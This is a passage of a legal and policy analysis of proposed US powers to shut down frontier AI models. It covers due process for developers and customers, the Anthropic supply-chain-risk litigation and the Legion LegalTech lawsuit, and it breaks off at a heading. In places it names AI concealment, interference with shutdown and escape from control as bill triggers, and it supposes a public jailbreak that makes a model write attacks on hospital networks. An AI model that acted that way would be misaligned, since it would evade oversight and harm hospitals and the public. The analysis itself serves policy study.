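Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier developers. Anthropic's version would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argues that if Congress overrides many state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

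Hashim says Anthropic's draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He has a point if courts would uphold orders like the one in June, because Commerce can send an export control letter within hours and a petition takes longer. But the June letter's legal basis is doubtful, and it did not cover Americans in the United States. For those users, the draft would create a power that officials now lack, although it would be slow to use.

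In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 陈 (2026) observes that no publicly disclosed AI incident has reached the draft's threshold. This shows how high the threshold is, but the test concerns future harm, so it does not require a past disaster.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After several days of criticism, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections. Hashim himself says the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

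### The three texts compared

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident: loss of control, concealment, interference with shutdown, or unintended conduct causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage | Present or impending risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable and imminent risk of the same size, from a bioweapon, cyberattack or escape from control |
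| Decision-maker | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, on Commerce's petition |
| Standard of proof | None stated | Preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" at a hearing and a written finding | Commerce must persuade a judge who owes it no deference |
| Narrowest available remedy | Suspending one account or pattern of use | Restricting one use, group or means of access | Blocking release or use; no narrower order reported |
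| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None reported |
| Review | Reconsideration by the Secretary; appeals court | Hearing at Commerce; district court after a final order | Judge decides before any block |
| Protection for dependent users | Notice where practicable; officials consider backup systems when writing rules | No specific duty; Commerce must lift unneeded restrictions | Judge must consider harm to users |

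### A jailbreak, but no harm yet

Suppose someone posts a jailbreak for a hosted model with tens of millions of users. The jailbreak lets anyone write working attacks on hospital networks, but nobody has yet carried one out.

Homeland Security probably could not issue an order under the AI Kill Switch Act. Nobody has died, so officials would have to argue that the jailbreak is a loss of control because the model is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The developer could answer that the model is obeying its user, whereas the bill's examples concern systems that disobey instructions or change their own restrictions. The developer has the better argument, and if only researchers in a structured test are known to have used the jailbreak, the bill's exclusion for testing would rule out an order. The bill would therefore probably not have authorised the June shutdown, since Amazon researchers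 found that jailbreak and no attack followed. Yet the sponsors cite the shutdown as a reason for the bill, which they say also deals with models that have "insufficient guardrails".

Homeland Security could still prepare for such a case in its standing rules by requiring companies to be able to disable a capability when there is a "credible risk" of an incident. Commerce could also use export law again.

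The FRONTIER Act would allow an immediate order if the attacks could plausibly cause mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department could suspend the model's exploit writing until the developer installed a better filter, and hospitals could keep using the model for everything else. The department could instead suspend the whole model, in which case the developer would have to wait for the hearing or apply for partial relief.

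The developer might argue, as Anthropic did in June, that other public models can do the same thing. The bill partly supports this argument, because it counts help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". But a separate exclusion for public information covers only information from sources other than general-purpose AI models. Commerce could reply that help from a rival chatbot does not count as public. Congress would do well to settle this before passing the bill, because it was one of the main disagreements in June.

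Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. A public jailbreak that anyone could use against hospitals might be enough, particularly if criminals were already discussing it. A laboratory demonstration probably would not be enough. The model would stay online until the judge ruled or granted a temporary order, and the developer could use that time to repair its filter. This process protects users from losing the service over a mistaken warning, but it leaves them exposed for longer if officials are right about the danger.

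The FRONTIER Act suits this case best because it permits fast, narrow action. It also lets the Commerce Secretary choose between a narrow order and a broad one, with no court review of the evidence at first.

### Proposals for limiting shutdown orders

Several think tanks proposed procedures after the June shutdown. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado recommends treating a jailbreak much as the software industry treats a newly discovered security flaw. Officials would disclose it confidentially to the developer, allow a fixed period for repairs, and escalate only if the repair failed. Even then, they would first restrict the dangerous behaviour or limit the model to vetted users. Maldonado also proposes written notice and an appeal for developers, and a standard severity rating for jailbreaks.

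Maldonado would also require officials to show, before restricting a US-hosted model, that no open-weight or foreign model already has the same ability. Otherwise, a restriction might only push users towards models that no US authority can repair or switch off. Under this rule, Commerce would have had to answer Anthropic's evidence about Kimi K2.7. But officials would have to test many models during an emergency, and a rival that matched the US model on a few simple tests might still be much less dangerous overall.

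The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* proposes separating evaluation from enforcement. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would assess a model, and Commerce's export control bureau could restrict it only based on a written finding from CAISI. This would spell out the vague division of work that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, described to Congress in July. The paper acknowledges that CAISI is underfunded and that companies may stop sharing information with it if that information can lead to a shutdown.

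The same proposal would require the government to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending public access to a model. The government would have to send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. Early notice would have helped Congress in June, when members had to ask for the evidence by letter. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the June shutdown, although it might have weakened Commerce's bargaining position. The requirement of ongoing harm goes too far, because it would rule out any order in the hospital example until someone had used the jailbreak. The Atlantic Council nevertheless believes its rules would leave the government free to act against a genuine threat.

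The Center for American Progress accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict models. It wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override, whichever statute the administration uses. Neither House bill provides for an override. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote that bypasses the president, so an override would have to be a new law, passed over a veto if necessary. A short time limit would help a developer more, because the order would end unless officials renewed it.

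### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Neither House bill appears to have come to a vote, and both face the same January deadline as the Remote Access Security Act.

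Senators are also drafting bills that would compete with the House bills. In September, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks, and AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on an unpublished draft, Semafor reported. Cruz described the bill as covering "biological or nuclear threats". If the final text is that narrow, it will not cover hacking, the ability that led to the June shutdown. Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a much stricter bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

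## What process is a developer owed before a restriction takes effect?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would normally have to hear from a developer before suspending its model. Export control law lets the department act by letter, without a hearing. The Fifth Amendment sets a minimum in both cases by forbidding the federal government to take anyone's liberty or property "without due process of law". *Procedural due process*, the part of this guarantee that concerns notice and hearings, ordinarily entitles a developer to both before the government acts. In an emergency the government can act first, but it must then hear the developer promptly.

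The two conflicting rulings on the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk addressed how far a claim of national security changes this rule.

### Does the developer have a protected interest?

To be owed process, a developer has to show that the government is taking away its liberty or property. Property includes contracts and other benefits that a person already has a legal right to keep, but not benefits that a person only hopes to get. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university teacher's one-year contract ran out and the university did not offer him another. The Supreme Court held that he had no property interest in a second contract, so the university did not owe him a hearing.

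Courts find a loss of liberty when the government publicly stigmatises someone and also takes away a legal right, a combination lawyers call "stigma-plus". A damaged reputation alone is not enough. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), officials posted notices that named a woman as an excessive drinker and barred shops from selling her alcohol.

A developer is owed a hearing only if the government is also singling it out. In 1915 the Supreme Court held that Denver landowners were not owed a hearing when officials raised every property valuation in the city by the same proportion. Similarly, if Congress set one published threshold for all AI models, it would not owe each developer a hearing. A letter that restricts two named models from one company does single out that company.

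### The *Mathews* balance

The usual test for how much process is due comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that officials should have given him a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much more procedure would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of more procedure.

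Eldridge lost. Officials had relied mostly on medical reports, they had let him respond in writing, and he could have a full hearing later, with back payments if he won. So an exchange of documents can be enough process before the government acts. The back payments made it easier to justify delaying the full hearing, but a developer that wins after a mistaken shutdown has no obvious way to recover its lost revenue from the government.

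### When can the government act first?

In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy food it considered rotten without first hearing the owner, who could sue afterwards if the food had been sound. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) concerned a power closer to an AI shutdown. Congress had let inspectors stop work at a coal mine immediately if it endangered the public. The Court upheld this power, partly because the statute defined the danger and a mine owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

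In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the Supreme Court said that in the cases where it had allowed seizure without a prior hearing, the seizure directly served an important public interest, there was a special need for very prompt action, and a government official made the decision under a narrowly drawn statute.

Sometimes advance notice would defeat the purpose of a restriction. For example, the Treasury can freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without notice, because the group would otherwise move it.

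### What must the government disclose?

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is the main precedent on evidence in national security cases. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought several wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace used by the US Navy. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, restricted work at the sites, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell, with neither showing the company the evidence.

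The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that this violated due process. The government had to tell Ralls what it proposed to do, show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but did not have to disclose the classified evidence.

The statute in *Ralls* barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges held that they could still review the procedure. A developer could use the same reasoning against an export control letter, since the export statute does not bar constitutional claims either.

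The judges in *Ralls* sent the case back so that the company could see the evidence and reply. They did not decide whether the wind farms were dangerous, and the government remained free to reach the same decision again.

### The supply-chain-risk case in California

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

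On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

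Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, finished a four-page risk memo afterwards, on 2 March. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter the next day. The designation took effect immediately, and the company had 30 days to appeal. It did not see the memo until after it had sued.

Hegseth had used two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 lets him exclude a supplier from national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, a 2018 law, covers supply-chain security in government purchasing. Companies must challenge decisions under section 4713 directly in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

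On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and both social media orders. Her order did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers by lawful means. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment (a win without a trial) on most of its claims.

#### Lin's due process ruling

Lin found a liberty interest under the stigma-plus rule. The government had labelled Anthropic an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work, which the company expected to cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures. She did not need to decide whether Anthropic had also lost property.

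The memo illustrates the risk of error, and a short exchange of letters might have prevented the mistake. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, and that the department and its cloud providers tested every new version before using it. The government eventually stopped defending Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a corrupted model in future.

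Lin did not consider that an emergency either. The department decides when to install a new model, so it could have heard from Anthropic first. She required notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond at least in writing, as the D.C. Circuit had in similar cases. Secrecy did not prevent this, because the government had filed its whole record publicly.

The government also argued that it had followed section 3252, which allows it to limit what it discloses. Lin answered that obeying a statute does not excuse the government from following the Constitution. She accepted that officials could often make such a designation without warning, such as when the company was foreign and had no due process rights or when the urgency was real.

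#### Retaliation and the statute

Lin held that the government had also punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. A company claiming retaliation must show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael's memo listed the company's dealings with the press among the reasons for the designation. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company.

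Lin also found that the designation violated the statute. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a system, but Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The statute also required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and to explain this to Congress. He asserted that none was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered the alternatives.

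These findings affected Anthropic's remedy. When the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors in earlier security designations, it sent the designations back to the agency but left them in force. Lin refused to leave Anthropic's designation in force because Hegseth had also exceeded his statutory authority. A developer that proves only a due process violation may therefore get a hearing while its model stays offline.

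### The ruling in Washington

Anthropic did much worse in challenging the section 4713 designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation while it considered the case, although it agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains important AI technology during an active conflict.

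This was an interim decision, so it did not settle whether the designation was lawful. On 25 September the same three judges upheld the designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution.

CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit majority said judgments about national security deserve "more deference". Section 4713 covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a system, which the majority read to include openly enforcing contract limits, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion through deception. She objected that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the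 department thought unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes, which are worded differently, than on due process. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argued that Hegseth had skipped the procedure section 4713 requires, did not qualify for its emergency exception, and had violated due process by giving the company no chance to rebut the facts. The court rejected the challenge. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) describes the result as approval of an immediate blacklisting on urgent national security grounds.

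Five weeks earlier, in *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit had required notice, unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before the Pentagon labelled a firm a "Chinese military company". The outcomes most likely differed because the majority accepted Hegseth's claim of urgency. That claim was weak because, as Anthropic pointed out in its emergency motion, the department wanted the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

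Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Clearinghouse listed it as still open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit. At both sides' request, that court put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

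The D.C. Circuit's final position will matter for AI regulation because several of the proposed shutdown powers would send developers to courts in Washington. But the September ruling is a weak precedent for shutting down a service offered to the public. It concerned military purchasing, and governments have always had wide freedom to choose their suppliers, whereas an order that stops a company from serving the public interferes with dealings between private parties.

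### How much deference should officials get?

The government may be justified in withholding evidence about who is using a model. If an intelligence agency learns from an informant that a hostile group is using it, for example, telling the developer could expose the informant. *Ralls* allows the government to withhold classified evidence from the affected company, and a judge can read that evidence privately. Secrecy is seldom justified for evidence of a flaw in the model, such as a jailbreak, because the developer already knows its own model and has to learn how the jailbreak works in order to fix it.

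The need for speed is a better argument for acting before a hearing. Attackers can share a working jailbreak within minutes, and nobody can undo a successful attack. A month-long hearing could leave hospitals and power companies exposed throughout. But the reason for freezing a terrorist group's money without warning hardly applies to a developer, which doesn't want to help the attackers and may be able to stop them fastest.

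The third argument is that judges cannot evaluate frontier models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. Their concern is reasonable, since even developers cannot fully predict their models. But if unpredictability were enough to justify exclusion, officials could exclude any AI company they distrusted. In California, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model.

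Judges' lack of expertise is a good reason to accept an agency's technical conclusion after the agency has heard from the developer, but a poor reason to let the agency skip that step, because judges who cannot check the science depend more heavily on a fair procedure. The Supreme Court took a middle position in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. It deferred to the government's view of the danger but said that national security does "not warrant abdication of the judicial role".

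### A 90-minute order against a live service

Suppose a researcher privately reports a jailbreak that makes a hosted model write working cyberattack code. The model has tens of millions of users. Officials give the developer 90 minutes to take it offline.

The developer has a strong private interest. It probably has property rights in its customer contracts, and it will lose revenue and trust that it may never recover. The longer people have relied on the model, the more harm a mistaken restriction will do. But heavy use also strengthens the government's side, because more people can try the jailbreak.

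Mistakes are likely at this speed. Officials may not know whether the jailbreak works reliably, whether other public models can do the same thing, or whether the developer can block it by the evening. The developer can help answer all three questions if officials show it the prompts and the results. A few hours of written exchange would take little effort and could prevent a serious error.

The result therefore depends mainly on urgency. If only the researcher knows the method, the government can hardly justify refusing the developer a day to respond. If the method is public and criminals are using it against hospitals, officials can act before hearing from the developer. They would still owe the developer written reasons and the unclassified evidence as soon as possible, and a decision on its objections within days. *Hodel* suggests that a statute that defines the danger and provides a fast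 route to relief would be upheld. An order based on a law written for another purpose would fit the *Fuentes* conditions less well.

A narrower measure can also remove the emergency. If the developer can disable exploit writing for everyone within the 90 minutes, the public is safe while the two sides argue about the rest, and the government has little reason to shut down the whole model before a hearing. Procedural due process does not itself require the least restrictive order, but an official who ignores an effective partial fix will struggle to show that waiting for a hearing would have been too dangerous. If the jailbreak defeats every safeguard and nobody can contain it, a full shutdown is much easier to defend.

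The government has a partial defense if it spoke to the developer first, as it did with Anthropic on 12 June. Due process is flexible, and a telephone call can count as a hearing. But the call is useful only if the developer hears enough of the evidence to answer it, and the person on the other end is still willing to change the decision. A demand to comply within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat, gives the developer notice but very little chance to respond.

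### A refusal to approve an unreleased model

Suppose Congress has required a licence for frontier models, and a developer has finished a model that no customer has used. An agency refuses to license it because it did too well on a hacking test.

The developer may have trouble showing a protected interest. If the statute obliges the agency to approve every model that meets published criteria, a developer whose model meets them has a reasonable claim to the licence. If the agency may refuse for any reason, the developer's hope of getting a licence is probably not a protected interest under *Roth*, although the developer might still have a right to prompt court review under the First Amendment. Because the administration's present review is voluntary, officials could argue that they have refused nothing and so owe no process.

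Even if the developer has a protected interest, it has less to lose than in the first case, because nobody's work stops. It loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors, which can be expensive, but it keeps the model and may be able to release it later.

The government also has less reason to hurry, because the model is still on the developer's own servers. Lin's reasoning about future versions of Claude fits this case well, because a government that controls whether a model goes into use can listen before it decides. The risk of error is also considerable, because officials are predicting how people would misuse a model that nobody outside the company has used. Before making a refusal final, officials should give the developer the test results and their reasons, and let it respond with its own tests. Classified test questions could stay secret, but the agency would need to describe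 the failure well enough for the developer to answer it.

A written procedure would probably be enough, as it was for Eldridge. A firm deadline would help the developer more than a courtroom hearing, because a long delay can do much of the same harm as a refusal. The agency might also approve the model only for vetted users or only with a particular filter. If officials refuse to discuss either option, the extra procedure would help the developer more, because it would force officials to explain why.

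A restriction can be urgent even when the model is unreleased and has no users. If thieves are about to steal the model's weights, or the developer plans to publish them tomorrow, officials may have only hours to prevent something they cannot undo. A short hold followed by a prompt hearing would then be justified. If the developer tells the agency its release date well in advance, the agency has time to hear from the developer first, so the planned release no longer justifies acting before a hearing.

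## What can customers do when a service they depend on is withdrawn?

The developer of a restricted model can usually demand a hearing, at least after the order is issued, because the order names the developer. But the Constitution gives customers little say in an order addressed to someone else, and their contracts generally excuse a provider that obeys the government. Customers can ask a court to strike down an unlawful order, but the government may withdraw it before the court rules.

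### The utility cases

The best precedent for customers is the US Supreme Court's *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978). Willie and Mary Craft bought a house in Memphis that had two sets of gas and electricity meters, and for about a year the city's utility sent them two bills a month. The utility cut off their service five times for non-payment. Mary Craft missed work to visit its offices, but nobody there explained the double billing or told her how to dispute it.

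The Court held that the Crafts had a property right in continued service, because Tennessee law let a utility cut off a customer only for good cause. Before cutting off service, the utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill and let them meet an employee with the power to correct it. The Court thought a later lawsuit was an inadequate substitute, because the sums were usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer and losing water or heating even briefly can endanger health. Mistakes were also fairly common. In New York, 16% of the complaints that regulators investigated led to adjustments in the customer's favour.

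An AI customer would struggle to show the kind of property right the Crafts had. Their right came from Tennessee's rules for utilities, while an AI customer's rights come mainly from a contract, which usually lets the provider suspend the service on several grounds.

The Crafts' utility was also publicly owned, which mattered because constitutional due process binds governments. Metropolitan Edison, a private company in Pennsylvania, cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity in 1971 in a dispute over unpaid bills. *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Company Brief for the Petitioner* argued that electricity was essential to life and health, so due process required notice and an oral hearing first. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected her claim because the company was private, without deciding whether it had treated her fairly. The state regulated the company heavily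 and had let the company's disconnection rules take effect, but had not ordered the disconnection.

*Jackson* rules out a due process claim when an AI company bans a user or retires a model on its own initiative, but it is much less of an obstacle when the government orders the withdrawal. Legion LegalTech, the legal software company that sued over the June order, stressed in its complaint that the withdrawal was the government's decision. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* (2026) quotes Legion's statement that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access" and complied under threat of enforcement.

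This argument is harder for American users in the United States to make, because the June letter did not cover them. They could point to the earlier demand, made by telephone, to remove the models for everyone.

### Why *O'Bannon* is the hardest obstacle

Even when the government is clearly responsible for a shutdown, customers have to show that the shutdown took something from them as well as from the provider. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the US Supreme Court considered a Philadelphia nursing home with about 180 elderly residents. Inspectors found that the home failed seven of eighteen federal conditions, and officials decided to stop paying for care there. Six residents asked for a hearing before the payments stopped, arguing that they would have to move and that moving could make frail people seriously ill or kill them.

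The Court assumed that some residents would suffer severe hardship and still held that the government owed them no hearing. It distinguished action that directly affects a person's legal rights from action against a third party that affects the person "only indirectly or incidentally". The residents kept their Medicaid benefits and could use them at any other qualified home. The Court compared them to a family that depends on a father facing criminal charges, which may suffer badly if he goes to prison but has no right to take part in his trial.

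The Court distinguished *Memphis Light* with the example of a public utility that cuts off a nursing home for not paying its bills, forcing the home to close. The residents may have rights against the home, but they have no constitutional right to join its dispute with the utility. An AI company's customers are in much the same position when the Commerce Department restricts the company. The customers can also move to another provider, as the residents could.

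*O'Bannon* is very difficult for AI users because it makes their best fact, heavy dependence on the service, irrelevant. That dependence would count for a lot in the *Mathews* balance, but a court reaches that balance only after finding that the government has taken a protected interest. The residents of Town Court did not meet that requirement, even though they were losing their homes.

#### Ways around it

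In a footnote, the Court left open the possibility that someone could be entitled to a hearing if the government acted against one person "for the purpose of punishing or restraining another". The June letter fits this description fairly well, since officials restricted Anthropic to keep foreign persons away from its models.

Many of the people who fit the exception have no constitutional rights to assert. The Supreme Court repeated in 2020, in a case about foreign aid groups, that foreigners outside US territory have no such rights. That would exclude the UK's AI Security Institute from using the exception. The institute was testing the two models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). American users have constitutional rights, but the letter was not aimed at them. The exception would work best for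 a foreign student in Boston, or for an American company whose staff are foreign.

The same footnote gives two reasons for the result in *O'Bannon* that apply less well to AI. The first is that officials were enforcing the rules for the residents' benefit, whereas the June order protected other people from what users might do. The second is that the home had "a strong financial incentive to contest" the decision, so someone would argue for keeping it open. Anthropic also had a financial incentive, but it needed the government's cooperation to get its models back. After Legion sued, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Customers can fairly argue that a provider in that position will not represent their interests, though a court might answer that the incentive existed whether or not the provider acted on it.

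Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result in *O'Bannon* but called the majority's analysis "simplistic and unsatisfactory". He could not see how the residents' move was incidental when a basic purpose of the decision was to make them move. That criticism applies even more strongly to a hosted model, because an order to take one offline works only by cutting off its users. But Blackmun wrote only for himself, and lower courts have to follow the majority.

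A sympathetic court might require officials to read written submissions from major customers, or to give hospitals a few days to switch to another model, but it would not order hearings for millions of subscribers.

Customers can avoid *O'Bannon* by arguing that the government had no power to issue the order. The residents in that case wanted to take part in a decision under what the Court called "valid regulations". These customers would be asking only for a judge to decide whether the order was legal, not for a hearing at the agency. They would still need *standing*, meaning an injury that the order caused and that a court can remedy. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court let ranchers and irrigation districts challenge a wildlife agency's opinion addressed to another agency, because the opinion in practice determined how much water they would get. A customer whose provider shut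 down under threat of prosecution has at least as good a claim to standing.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, made that kind of claim in *Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225, which it filed in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic was not a party. The defendants included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

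Legion was well placed to sue. It is an American company, so it has constitutional rights, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, whom the June letter plainly covered. The government could not easily argue that these developers lost access only because Anthropic was being cautious about American users.

#### The claims and the injury

According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion alleged that the order exceeded the government's authority under the export control and emergency powers statutes and violated the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The APA claim was probably the weakest, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from that law. Legion's other arguments about export law partly concerned speech. According to the Harvard Law Review, the exclusion for published software and the sanctions exception for informational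 materials both protect free access to information.

Legion also said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which it described as integral to its platform. The Next Web reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement during the case.

To get an injunction, Legion had to show harm that a later victory could not repair. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It probably chose the word "existential" because the federal appeals court in Washington has held since 1985 that a recoverable financial loss counts as irreparable only if it threatens the existence of the business. Legion argued that AI advances so quickly that a company that falls behind during a suspension cannot catch up. It also said the order had sidelined its engineers.

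The argument about lost ground is plausible for a start-up whose competitors are waiting for the same model. The claim that Legion's survival was at stake is harder to accept. TechRadar reports that Legion was still integrating the newly released model into its products, and Anthropic's older models kept working. A company that had relied on one model for a year would have a much better case.

#### How the case ended

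Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued. The withdrawal ended the order that Legion had asked the judge to vacate. Federal courts can decide only live disputes, and a case becomes *moot* when the court has nothing left to put right.

The Crafts' case also risked becoming moot, because by the time it reached the Supreme Court they understood the double billing and nobody was threatening to cut them off. The Court could still decide the case because they had also asked for damages. Legion did not really have that option. The Crafts had sued local officials under a civil rights law that allows damages, but no equivalent law lets a company collect damages from the United States for an unlawful export order. A customer of a restricted AI model will therefore usually ask only for the order to end, and the government can make the case moot by ending it.

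Legion could have tried two exceptions to the rule that courts dismiss moot cases. Courts will hear a dispute that is "capable of repetition, yet evading review", meaning that it ends too soon to be litigated fully and the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face it again. Eighteen days is certainly too short. Courts are also wary of dismissing a case because the defendant has voluntarily stopped the disputed conduct. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took a man off the No Fly List during his lawsuit and said it would not put him back on the list based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because the government had not shown that it would not do the same thing to him again. After the withdrawal on 30 June, Commerce remained free to send Anthropic another letter.

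These were respectable arguments, but Legion, a start-up, already had its model back and would have had to pay for a long dispute over whether the case could proceed at all. It dropped the suit. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, announced this on 31 July in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process". The suit ended without a ruling on that question for other customers to rely on.

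Timing is part of the difficulty. Legion sued eleven days after the order, when only seven days were left. A customer who wants a ruling would have to ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. The customer would have to ask before it had much evidence of harm or of the government's reasons.

### Do users have a right to receive a model's answers?

Irreparable harm is easier to show with a speech claim than with Legion's statutory claims. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), three Supreme Court justices wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is irreparable harm, and courts have followed them since. A user with a good speech claim therefore does not have to show that a business is about to fail.

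The First Amendment protects readers as well as speakers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that people return a card to the Post Office to receive "communist political propaganda" sent to them from abroad. The Court held that this burdened the addressee's rights. In a concurring opinion, Justice William Brennan noted that the case did not depend on the rights of the senders, who included foreign governments. This reasoning helps AI users because a court can protect people who read a model's answers without deciding that the model has rights.

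In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a state law that made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social networks that children could join. The state had prosecuted Lester Packingham, who had been convicted years earlier, for using Facebook to celebrate the dismissal of a traffic ticket. The Court accepted that protecting children was important but held that the law restricted far more speech than necessary. It suggested that the state could instead ban specific conduct, such as using a website to contact a child. An AI user could similarly argue that a restriction should block exploit code and leave the rest of the service available.

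Users still have to show standing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), plaintiffs complained that officials had pressed social networks to remove other users' posts. The Court said that someone who claims a right to listen needs a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker". A customer who pays for a model and writes its prompts has a closer connection to its answers than most readers have to a stranger's posts, but someone who only hoped to try Fable 5 one day does not.

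The government could reply that it is regulating hacking, and that any effect on speech is incidental. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar New York officials from closing an adult bookshop that customers were using for prostitution. But the prostitution had nothing to do with the books. A model produces exploit code and essays the same way, as text written in reply to a prompt, so shutting down an AI service is harder to separate from restricting speech.

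#### What *TikTok v. Garland* implies

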